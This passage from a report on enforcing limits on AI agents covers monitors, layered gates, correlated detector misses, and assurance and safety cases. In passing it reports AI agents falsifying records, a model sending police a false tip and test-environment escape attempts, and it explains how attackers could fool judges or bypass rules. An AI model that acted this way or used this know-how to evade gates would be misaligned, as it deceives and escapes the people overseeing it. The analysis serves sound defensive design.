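Designers who rely on detectors reply that the miss rate matters less if they limit the damage a miss can do, for example by narrowing what the agent may do. The assistant's rule on personal data needs a detector only for recipients who aren't on the approved list. If the user forbids all email to those recipients, the gate can handle every case by looking up a name, and no personal data can reach them by email. But then the assistant can't email anyone new without asking.

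An exact limit can also restrict the damage when a detector that the user keeps makes an error. If a fraud detector misses a fraudulent invoice and the assistant pays it, the payment cap still limits the loss to $500 a day for that recipient, however convincing the invoice was.

Some of the organisations whose tests went wrong in the summer have since narrowed what agents can reach. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. In August, Anthropic also introduced a detector for high-risk tests that blocks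 attempts to escape the test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay that comes with reviewing actions afterwards, but the detector has less evidence available than a later reviewer would.

Holding back an action's effects gives the detector more evidence before they become irreversible. Hempel and colleagues built a monitor for coding agents that does this. Suppose an agent follows a set-up guide from the web and adds a small script to a project. Many legitimate guides call for the same step, so the step alone isn't enough to identify an attack. The monitor keeps the change in a private copy while the agent continues working. If the script later runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider, the monitor's fixed policy blocks the request, and the attempt gives the judge good evidence for discarding the script.

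The judge in this design decides only the cases that the policy leaves open, so a mistake by the judge can't release something that the policy forbids. On AgentDojo, letting a language model decide those cases instead of refusing them all made no measurable difference to the number of successful attacks.

Delay helps only if the evidence turns up in time. A script that does nothing suspicious until next month will look harmless when the monitor has to decide. When tracing where data came from, Hempel and colleagues also assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise the data's origin. If it does, the monitor may release something it should have refused.

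## Whether adding layers makes bypass less likely

Every detector misses some violations, so designers often make an action pass several checks, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual argument for it in AI, which is that no single safety technique is good enough, but several techniques that could each prevent a failure can together make failure much less likely.

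*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that layered checks make unlawful acts by AI agents less likely, but doesn't claim that they make such acts impossible. Its proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register every agent to a legally responsible person or company and check the agent's actions against legal documents that software can apply. An action might have to pass a fixed rule, a model that interprets rules written in ordinary language, a person, and a gate belonging to the other party in the deal. An unlawful act would get through only if it passed every check that applied to it.

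AULA combines three layers for agents that can copy themselves. A sandbox restricts what each copy can reach, an individual mandate restricts what it may do, and a master mandate limits all the copies together. Blycha and colleagues expect the combination to reduce harm more than any one layer would, "because a failure at one layer can be checked at another". They have not yet run the simulations that would test this.

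Layers back each other up only when they check for the same violation, and these layers partly check for different ones. If each copy of the payment assistant keeps its own running totals, fifty copies could pay the same builder $25,000 in a day without breaking their individual caps. Only the master mandate would stop them, so if someone sets its limit wrongly, no other layer will catch the mistake.

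### Three layers that each miss 1%

Suppose three layers check the assistant's emails for personal data. Each misses 1% of violations, and a violating email goes out only if all three miss it. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If all three layers miss the same emails, the chance is one in a hundred, the same as with a single layer.

Common-cause failures, in which one fault or trick defeats several layers at once, fall between these extremes. Suppose a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, such as a fault that strips out attachments before any layer reads the email. That cause alone lets through 0.1% of violations, or one in a thousand. Each layer misses another 0.9% for other reasons, but all the layers miss the same violation this way less than once in a million, which adds almost nothing to the total.

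| Layers | Independent misses | A tenth of misses share a cause | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

With a shared cause, the second layer brings nearly all the benefit, and a fourth makes no visible difference.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a design for layered safeguards on generative AI, gives the general formula. Let γ be the chance that the shared cause is present, and let ε₁ to εₙ be the layers' miss rates when it is absent. If the misses are then independent, the chance that every layer misses is at most

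γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ.

To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 on this basis, a developer must first show that γ is below 1 in 10,000. Better detectors can't make up for a larger γ. Eslamimehr says layers often share training data, underlying models, rule categories and infrastructure, and wants developers to estimate γ from simulated attacks. Such an estimate leaves out any shared weakness the testers didn't think of, and an attacker who finds one can use it on every attempt.

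### What holds whatever the dependence

Even an operator who knows nothing about how the misses overlap can set a limit. Every violation that gets past all the layers must get past the best one, so the combined miss rate can't exceed the best layer's own. Ray states this with a matching lower bound, for a gate that blocks an action if any of its m judges objects. If the judges' miss rates are β₁ to βₘ, then

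max(0, β₁ + … + βₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ min(β₁, …, βₘ).

If three layers each miss 1% of emails, they all miss the same email between 0 and 1% of the time. The rate would be 0 if the layers never missed the same email, which is lower than it would be if their misses were independent.

Adding layers can also raise the false-alarm rate. The combined rate is at least the highest of the individual rates and at most their sum, so three layers that each block 5% of legitimate emails will together block between 5% and 15%. In the worst case, the three layers protect no better than one but block 15% of legitimate emails.

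For two layers, the correlation between their misses, ρ, gives the exact rate:

P(both miss) = ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂)).

If two layers each miss 1% of bypass attempts and their misses have a correlation of only 0.1, both layers miss 0.109% of attempts, about eleven times the 0.01% rate for independent layers. When misses are rare, even a weak correlation adds more to the joint miss rate than the product of the individual miss rates does.

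### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the computer runs them all and takes a majority vote. Software engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether a simplified missile-defence system should launch an interceptor.

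Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if they failed independently.

Based on the experiment's counts, a randomly chosen pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, far fewer than the 700 on which a single program failed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separate development is useless, as is sometimes claimed. But if failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together on about 0.4 inputs in a million, so assuming independence would have understated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

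Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985 that doesn't require the teams to share anything. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Averaged over all inputs, two programs written independently both fail with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the value we would get if the layers were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is above zero unless every input is equally hard.

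Suppose 2% of the emails that break the personal-data rule are hard to recognise. Each detector independently misses a random half of these and catches all the other violations, so its miss rate is 1%. A quarter of the hard emails get past two detectors. That is 0.5% of all violations, 50 times the rate if the detectors' misses were independent across all violations. With three detectors, 0.25% get through. Extra layers keep helping, unlike when misses have a shared cause, but each one only halves the misses instead of dividing them by 100.

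Littlewood and Douglas Miller later developed a theory in which different inputs can be hard for different development methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so systems built by two different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. For layered gates, it therefore matters more that the layers tend to fail on different cases than that different people built them.

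Programs written by language models show the same pattern as the students' programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve models and 224 programming problems. In that study, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

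### Language models as judges

An operator who wants a second opinion on an action may choose a judge from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that this makes less difference than one might expect. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more closely matched errors, even across companies. If that trend continues, newer judges will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be ones that other judges also make.

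Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

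9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 1 time in 11.

Kohli also tested whether difficulty explains the overlap, measuring difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed. Difficulty explained only about 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall, so an operator can't spot the shared mistakes by looking for cases that people find hard. This doesn't refute Eckhardt and Lee, since a question can be easy for people and hard for language models.

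A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two models that only return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the verdicts that one of these two models got wrong most confidently, the language models repeated its error 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors were independent. For the other model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected the two kinds of model to err in different places. The task was to score essays, conversations and answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to gates on actions.

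### A fixed rule and a judge

The closest evidence on gates comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang tested four language-model judges and a rule layer of 174 text patterns on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
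| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Adding the second judge to the first halved the misses, while adding the rules cut them to an eighth, even though the rules alone missed more violations than the second judge alone. This is probably because text patterns and language models fail in different ways. A pattern misses a dangerous command written in an unfamiliar form, while a judge may misread the purpose of a command that a pattern would catch.

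A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value. Yang added patterns for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the new patterns caught no violations that a panel of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of violations by the same count, yet it caught two or three of the violations that each panel had let through.

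How referrals are counted matters because one judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch. A referral is a catch only if someone reviews it and decides correctly.

The near-independence of rules and judges also has limits. The developers had tuned the rules on one of Yang's three collections of actions and patched them after seeing another. On the third, which covered areas outside the rules' targets, the rules missed 52.9% of violations, and their overlap with the judges was about midway between independent and complete. No attacker adapted to the gates in any of these tests. Yang points out that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, leaving only the judge to catch it.

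### Removing layers from Governed MCP

A pipeline with many layers may still depend on one of them. Son tested this in Governed MCP, the kernel gateway whose paths Son had to recount. It has six layers, which check:

- that the call is well formed;
- that the agent is trusted enough to use the tool;
- that the agent isn't making calls too fast;
- that the call contains no known attack phrases;
- that a language model doesn't consider the call dangerous;
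- that the call complies with twelve fixed principles.

Son ran 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous, through the full pipeline and through versions with layers removed. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms in one number, 2C / (2C + F + M), where C is the number of dangerous calls caught, F is the number of false alarms and M is the number of misses. A perfect gate scores 1.

| Version | Dangerous calls missed | F1 |
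|---|---|---|
| All six layers | 7 of 37 | 0.789 |
| Without the attack-phrase filter | 6 of 37 | 0.805 |
| Without the language model | 27 of 37 | 0.357 |
| Without either | 28 of 37 | 0.327 |

The scores imply nine false alarms in every version, so the drop from 0.789 to 0.357 comes entirely from extra misses. The language model accounted for 20 of the 30 catches. If an attacker learned to fool it, the other five layers would stop only about a quarter of these calls.

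The test doesn't show that the other layers are useless. For example, a rate limit has little effect on a list of separate calls. The slight improvement without the phrase filter is weak evidence against the filter. Any layer in this pipeline can refuse a call, so removing one shouldn't reduce the misses. The difference of one call may come from variation between runs. Son also wrote and labelled the calls.

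The result looks very different from Yang's, in which rules alone stopped most violations, but Yang's rules had been tuned and patched on most of the test actions. Rules are a strong second layer against dangers that someone has already described, but they offer little protection against new ones.

### A simple second layer that may be perfect

None of these measurements would let an operator multiply two miss rates with confidence. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…* (2012), Littlewood and John Rushby found a case where multiplication is legitimate, but it requires a number other than a miss rate for the second layer.

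Their system has two channels, and either can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, so engineers estimate how often it fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, which here means that it will never fail in this use. Engineers estimate the probability that it isn't. Both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect, so

P(both fail) = P(B imperfect) × P(both fail, given B imperfect) ≤ P(B imperfect) × P(A fails).

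The inequality pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. It also relies on A's failure on the next case being independent of whether B is perfect. For known values of the two probabilities, this holds because B either has a fault or doesn't before the case arrives. The failures of A and B on the same case aren't independent in this way, because a hard case can make both more likely.

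For the payment cap, let A be a language model that sees the day's total and misses 2% of transfers over the cap, and let B be the gate that keeps the running totals. If reviewers estimate a 1% chance of any fault in B, at most 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000, of over-cap transfers get through.

Littlewood and Rushby recognise that an assessor may have doubts about both channels at once. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same piece of software gives both channels the wrong amount, the operator has to add this to the bound, which rises to about 1 in 830. Most of the risk then comes from the shared input, so a better judge would hardly reduce the total.

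The second number is especially useful against an attacker. If the attacker learns to fool the language model every time, A's failure rate rises to 100%, and the bound becomes the 1% chance that B has a fault, plus the shared doubt. The 1% doesn't depend on which transfers the attacker tries or how many, but it covers only faults present from the start, so it doesn't apply if the attacker can change B's code or totals.

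### What could justify the second number

A claim that B is probably perfect needs evidence about the program itself:

- The code is short enough for several people to check every line.
- A small, trusted checker has verified a proof that the code enforces the cap.
- Reviewers have checked what the proof takes for granted, including the figure for the cap and the software that reads the amount from each request.
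- Long tests have found no failure, since even one would show that B is imperfect.

This evidence supports a high probability of perfection but not a specific figure such as 99%, which a track record could justify. By the reasoning that Littlewood and Strigini applied to developers' records, a developer would need to have built 98 earlier gates the same way, with no fault later found in any of them, to justify 99%. Few developers have such a record, so in practice the 99% figure is an expert judgement.

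A language model can't be channel B, because its builders already know that it sometimes makes mistakes. A list of dangerous patterns can't be channel B either if the rule is "do nothing dangerous", because the list is certainly incomplete. This result therefore doesn't apply to Baysal's two gates, a denylist followed by a judge, although Yang's figures suggest that they would complement each other in ordinary use. The rule on personal data has no perfect channel either, unless the user accepts the stricter ban on emailing anyone outside the approved list.

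### Which layers add protection

A second layer adds protection only against faults that defeat the first layer but leave the second working.

| Added layer | What it can catch | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A second language model with the same input | Some of the first model's errors | Cases both find hard, and facts neither can see |
| Fixed patterns beside a language model | Known dangers that the model misjudges | Dangers that nobody has described |
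| A running total beside a language model | Every transfer over the cap, if its code and inputs are right | Harmful payments under the cap |
| A network block beneath the gate | Tools that developers forgot to connect to the gate | Misuse of a permitted connection |
| Another organisation's gate with the same rules | Tampering with the first gate | Anything the rules leave out |

The last row applies to AULA. Blycha and colleagues spread their safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations, and they require separately administered gates to approve the most sensitive actions. This protects well against compromise, because an attacker who controls one gate can't approve such an action alone. But both parties' gates apply the same version of the clauses they share. If those clauses set a maximum price and list approved trading partners but don't mention misleading prices, both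 gates will allow a misleading offer.

AULA also restricts the component that learns from a person's past decisions. This component can narrow what the agent is allowed to do or ask for another approval, but it can't permit anything the rules forbid. If it errs or colludes with the agent, the operator loses the benefit of that layer, but the fixed rules still apply. By contrast, a layer that can overrule a refusal gives an attacker another way to bypass the rules.

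A person who relies on the agent's summary isn't an independent last layer, because a false summary would mislead both that person and a model that reads it. A manager approving a refund, for example, adds more protection by first looking up the customer's order in the shop's own records.

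## What assurance the claim would need

Anyone who claims that a limit cannot be bypassed has to give other people reason to believe it. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. If the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them.

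### Assurance cases and defeaters

An assurance case starts from a top claim, such as "the assistant cannot pay any recipient more than $500 a day", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence or a stated assumption. Every division includes a written explanation of why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might be false. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out rules for handling them. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the argument. Until someone has investigated the doubt, that part is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, including the top claim. If the investigation refutes the doubt, the argument stands, and the refutation stays on record for later reviewers who have the same doubt. If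 it confirms the doubt, the designers must change the system or the argument, or accept the flaw as a residual risk.

Suppose a reviewer notices that the assistant could send a recipient $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 at 12:01 a.m. The gate has applied its rule correctly, but this doesn't protect a user who wants to limit losses in any 24 hours. The designers can rewrite the rule to cover any 24-hour period, but the gate's totals would then have to fall as old payments expired, and the rule would no longer be in the class that Ray showed software can fully analyse in advance. Alternatively, the user can accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, consider it crucial that people make such judgements consciously and record them in the assurance case.

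Some engineers prefer eliminative argumentation, in which they list every reason they can think of why the top claim could be false and try to refute each one. This guards against looking only for favourable evidence, but a harm that nobody thought of will be missing from the list, just as it is missing from the rules.

Rushby (2020) points out in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that full knowledge of a system's safety would require omniscience, so people can achieve only well-justified belief. Rushby's standard for that belief is that reviewers have dealt with all doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change their conclusion. Even a very good assurance case therefore can't establish that bypass is impossible under all conditions, though it can support a claim that bypass is impossible under stated assumptions, or a bound on the risk.

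### Safety cases for AI systems

The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases for the most capable AI models a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have published templates and sketches of them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, think this research uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions are mostly arguments, made once a model is finished, that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they didn't crash in tests. They also criticise a template in which evidence supports a claim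 directly, with no argument to explain why the evidence is sufficient.

This criticism applies strongly to autonomy limits. For instance, withholding bank credentials from an agent does more to enforce the payment cap than any test on the finished system, and it is hard to do later if the agent's other tools already depend on those credentials.

Another critic, Greenblatt, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They acknowledge the danger of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality for approving a decision already made.

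AI makes such documents easier to produce. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-generated arguments can look coherent even if nobody understands them. They want the person who approves a system to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. That person would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

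They also identify attacks on the assurance process as a risk. The agents that falsified parts of their records at OpenAI show why this matters. If an assurance case relies on logs or summaries that the agent can write, the agent can falsify the evidence used to approve it.

### Seven claims in one

"These limits cannot be bypassed" combines at least seven claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

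| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules imply the limit that people intended | Worked examples, including awkward ones, that the user has approved | A permitted outcome that the user meant to prevent |
| Every path to a protected effect passes through the gate | An inventory of routes, network blocks, and credentials that only the gate holds | One effect with no matching approval in the gate's log |
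| The evaluator is correct and out of the agent's reach | A proof of the decision code, checks on its inputs, and attacks on its isolation | One wrong verdict, or one change by the agent to the code, totals or inputs |
| The gate refuses whatever it can't decide | Tests that disconnect the clock, database or judge | One action that goes ahead without a decision |
| Detectors have a bounded miss rate, even under attack | Tests on new violations, and attempts by skilled attackers who can adapt | More misses than the bound can plausibly explain |
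| The layers rarely fail together | Counts of the violations that all layers miss | A trick or fault that reliably defeats them all |
| Updates preserve all of this | Repeated proofs and tests for each version | A change that went live without them |

A single failure refutes the second, third or fourth claim, because each one covers every case. The fifth and sixth claims are about rates, so one failure may be consistent with them.

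The seven claims may not be enough. Suppose the gate approves one transfer of $300 and the bank carries it out twice. The rule was right, the request went through the gate, and the evaluator gave the correct verdict, but the recipient received $600. Wu and colleagues treat faithful execution as a separate condition from complete mediation. The list therefore needs an eighth claim, that what happens is exactly what the gate approved.

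Reviewers also have to judge how strong each piece of evidence is. SoundGate is the component that holds an agent's actions until a person decides. Khan used proof tools to verify a model of its decision logic, and another tool to search up to 75 million of the model's possible states. Khan then compared the model with the real program on 12 million operations and found no differences. This is good evidence that the program matches the model, but Khan does not call it a proof.

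Khan also decided exactly what would count as a violation before each framework test. This is worth copying, because a designer who sees the result first may be tempted to explain away a failure.

The fourth claim is easier to test if the designer lists the ways a gate can lack an answer. Wu and colleagues distinguish evidence that is unknown, missing, out of date or contradictory, and none of these can justify an action. They also tested whether a permission could be used more than once by making 32 simultaneous requests to use the same one, and exactly one request succeeded in each of 100 trials. They ran these tests on a small reference program for financial transfers, and they don't present them as evidence that a system in daily use would be secure.

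### The case for the payment cap

The top claim for the payment cap would be that the assistant cannot send more than $500 to any one account in a calendar day, as long as the listed assumptions hold.

The claim refers to an account rather than a person because one person can hold several accounts, and to a calendar day because the user has accepted the problem around midnight. It doesn't cover $500 payments to fifty strangers. If the user wants to limit those too, the same gate can keep a second total across all recipients.

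To establish that every payment passes through the gate, the bank gives the gate the only credential that can move money. A reviewer points out that standing orders could still bypass it. On Monday the assistant could schedule a $400 payment for Friday. The bank would send it on Friday without a check by the gate, which might allow another $500 to the same account that day. The designers therefore ask the bank for a credential that permits only single, immediate transfers. They also compare the bank statement with the gate's log every day, because any payment without a matching approval would refute the claim.

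The proof described earlier shows that the decision code enforces the cap. Reviewers separately check the software that reads the amount and account number. They also try to reach the gate's machine from the agent's sandbox.

Next, the testers disconnect the clock, restore an old copy of the totals and send amounts that make no sense. The gate must refuse transfers in each case. They also cut the connection just after the gate sends an instruction to the bank. The money may already have gone, so the gate must keep the amount in the day's total.

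The eighth claim depends on the bank rejecting duplicates and sending the approved amount to the approved account. The daily comparison would reveal a mistake only after the bank had sent the money.

The cap needs neither a detector nor a second layer, so the claims about detectors and layers don't apply. The user might add a language model to look for fraud, and its errors won't weaken the cap as long as the model can only block transfers.

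For updates, the machine starts the gate only if its code and the figure for the cap match the versions that the reviewers approved.

If reviewers can settle all these doubts, the case supports a "cannot" that holds as long as its assumptions do. This is possible because a program can calculate exactly whether a transfer is "more than $500", so one proof covers every transfer the assistant could propose. A breach is still possible, since an assumption may fail.

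### The case for the personal-data rule

Much of this argument also applies to the rule against emailing personal data to people who aren't on the approved list. The designers can list the email routes, put the gate on a separate machine and check that the gate blocks all email when the detector doesn't respond.

The argument fails at the third claim, that the evaluator is correct. Reviewers already know that the detector sometimes misses violations, and no available repair would eliminate these misses. The designers therefore have to state a failure rate instead of claiming that the rules "cannot" be bypassed.

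The first claim is also harder to establish, because people may disagree about what counts as personal data. Suppose two careful reviewers label the same test emails and disagree on 3% of the emails that at least one of them marks as a violation. A claimed miss rate of 0.1% would then mean little, because the reviewers don't agree on which emails the detector should have caught.

If testers can agree on a definition, the rule for clean test records gives the size of the test. To claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 1 violation in 1,000, they need about 3,000 violating emails, and the detector must catch all of them. If only 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's emails breaks the rule, testers would have to search about 3 million real emails to find that many. They would probably write most of the examples themselves instead, and a reviewer could reasonably object that invented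 violations may be easier to recognise than real ones.

If the gate uses two detectors, the testers should run both on the same emails and count the violations that both miss, instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

Putting an upper bound on attackers' chance of success requires separate trials with skilled teams. At least 59 teams would have to try, and all of them fail, to support a claim with 95% confidence that the next comparable team has at most a 5% chance of success.

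The resulting case has two separate claims:

- In ordinary use, these versions of the gate and detector miss at most 1 violation in 1,000.
- An attacker comparable to the test teams has at most a 5% chance of getting personal data out.

Suppose the assistant tries to send 20,000 emails a year, of which 20 break the rule. At the first rate, the user could expect at most one leak in about 50 years. If a malicious instruction made the assistant attempt 20 violations a day, the same miss rate would mean a leak about every 50 days.

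The user can still have a conditional "cannot" by accepting the stricter rule from earlier, which bans all email to people outside the approved list. Without that rule, more testing can lower the rate the designers can claim, but it can't prove that a bypass is impossible.

### Who answers for each assumption

Both cases depend on several people and organisations, and each assumption needs someone who can check it and is answerable if it fails. In the travel contract designed by Ciliberto and colleagues, the parties review the evidence about the tools before signing, then record each remaining assumption and who takes responsibility for it. The payment cap could have a similar record.

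| Assumption | Who answers for it | What an assessor needs to see | What reopens the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap is the limit the user wants | User | Approved examples, including payments around midnight | A new kind of payment or recipient |
| Only the gate can move money | Bank and operator | A list of all credentials, and failed attempts to pay without the gate | A new card, account or payment app |
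| The code enforces the cap | Developer | The code, and a proof that the assessor can check again | Any change to the code or the cap |
| The approved code is what runs | Hosting company | A signed record from the machine's processor | New hardware or system software |
| The clock and totals are right | Operator | Results of tests with faults and restored data | A new database or clock service |
| The agent can't reach the gate | Operator | Attempts to break the isolation by capable attackers | A new model or tool |

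The signed record in the fourth row comes from remote attestation, in which a processor certifies which software a machine has loaded. Ciliberto and colleagues use it so that the family and the travel agency can check what runs in the Airlock without trusting whoever hosts it. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't establish that the software is correct.

Replacing the assistant's model leaves the proof about the cap intact, but a model more capable than the attackers used in the isolation tests may find a way out that they missed. A new tool could also open another route to the money. Until someone repeats the affected checks, the top claim is unsupported, and the operator should suspend payments or go back to the previous version.

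Assessors also need to see the doubts that the designers considered, including those they dismissed. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and identified 16 things to record about such doubts, which they call defeaters. These include who raised the doubt and their expertise, which version of the system it concerned, what risk remains, and what should prompt another review. For the doubt about standing orders, that prompt might be the bank introducing a new type of payment. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records make it easier to game an audit. They have tried their format on only two systems, so its value in practice is still uncertain.

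Barrett and colleagues note that the leading AI developers don't currently supply safety cases for their models that customers could build into their own. This hardly affects the payment cap, because the case for the cap doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It matters much more for the personal-data rule if the detector is a commercial model, because the operator then has to test the detector from outside and repeat the tests whenever the developer changes it. An operator who doesn't learn of a change can't know that the old results no longer apply.

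### Ray's reporting standard

Designers who publish a guardrail (a check that can block an agent's actions) often report too little for anyone to build such a case. Ray proposes a minimum standard with four items:

1. The language in which the rules are written, the facts that the gate takes from outside, and the data it trusts.
2. The target miss rate and false-alarm rate.
3. Whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked it, with runs of the same tasks with and without the gate.
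4. The examples used to set the threshold, the reason to expect future violations to resemble them, and the allowance made for attackers.

The second item is included because many reports give only the probability that a detector scores a random violation higher than a random compliant action. Two detectors with the same figure can have very different false-alarm rates once an operator sets the miss rate at 1%. Ray's example of a proper target is to miss at most 5% of violations while blocking at most 10% of compliant actions.

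For the payment cap, the first item would show that the cap depends on a trusted clock, and most of the fourth would be irrelevant. For the personal-data rule, the fourth item matters most, because the designer must use it to state whether the miss rate allows for an attacker.

The standard covers the evaluator well but leaves out much of the rest of the case. A designer could report all four items fully without showing that every action passes through the gate, that the agent can't alter the gate, or that the results still hold after an update. Such a report is evidence for part of the claim.

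### Certificates for autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an outside body certify how independently an agent may operate. They define five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator makes the decisions, while an observer can only watch and use an emergency stop. An assistant that works alone but needs a signature for large refunds would be at the fourth level, with the user as approver.

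To get a certificate, a developer submits the agent and an "autonomy case", which argues that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, then runs its own private tests. The certificate applies to a specific model, set of tools and environment. If any of these changes, the developer has to renew it, though a minor update might need only a quick review.

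Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy by how much help an agent needs. Testers first run it on a set of tasks with nobody available, then allow the user to approve actions, and then increase the user's involvement until the agent succeeds. The first run is a useful check on an autonomy limit, because a properly limited agent should fail a task that requires approval when nobody is there to give it.

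But this would be weak evidence against bypass, because the tests measure how the agent behaves on ordinary tasks. An agent that waits for approval in every test may still go ahead when someone emails it to say the manager has already agreed. The levels also don't include spending limits, so an agent with a $500 cap and one with no cap could hold the same certificate. A certificate would mean more if the outside body also examined the gate that makes the agent wait. The proposal already allows this, since the developer can put any evidence into the autonomy case.

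### What existing schemes require

None of the main schemes that developers face today requires proof that a bypass is impossible in all circumstances.

| Scheme | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Voluntary unless a buyer or regulator demands it | Resistance to attackers of a stated strength, in a stated environment |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Law | Acceptable remaining risk, with human oversight |
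| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary | Acceptable risk with a safety margin |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Company policy | Risk low enough to proceed |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal standards, outside audits and board oversight |

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, comes closest to the assurance this claim would need. At all but the lowest of its seven assurance levels, the developer must design the product so that its security features "cannot be bypassed" and so that it can protect itself from tampering. These are essentially two of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor.

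The evaluation supports the claim only under stated conditions. The developer lists assumptions about the product's surroundings, and evaluators then attack it with a stated level of time, skill, knowledge and equipment. The product can pass even if they record weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit. The highest evaluation level adds formal mathematical work on the design. A certificate covers one version, and a significant change requires another evaluation.

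The payment gate would suit this kind of evaluation well. A buyer would still have to check which claims the evaluators tested, because a certificate for the gate's software may not cover how a particular household connects it to a bank.

The EU AI Act instead requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess whether people qualify for credit, to reduce risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. People must also be able to oversee the system and stop it. These duties will cover far more than security once they apply, but an ordinary household assistant probably won't be classed as high-risk.

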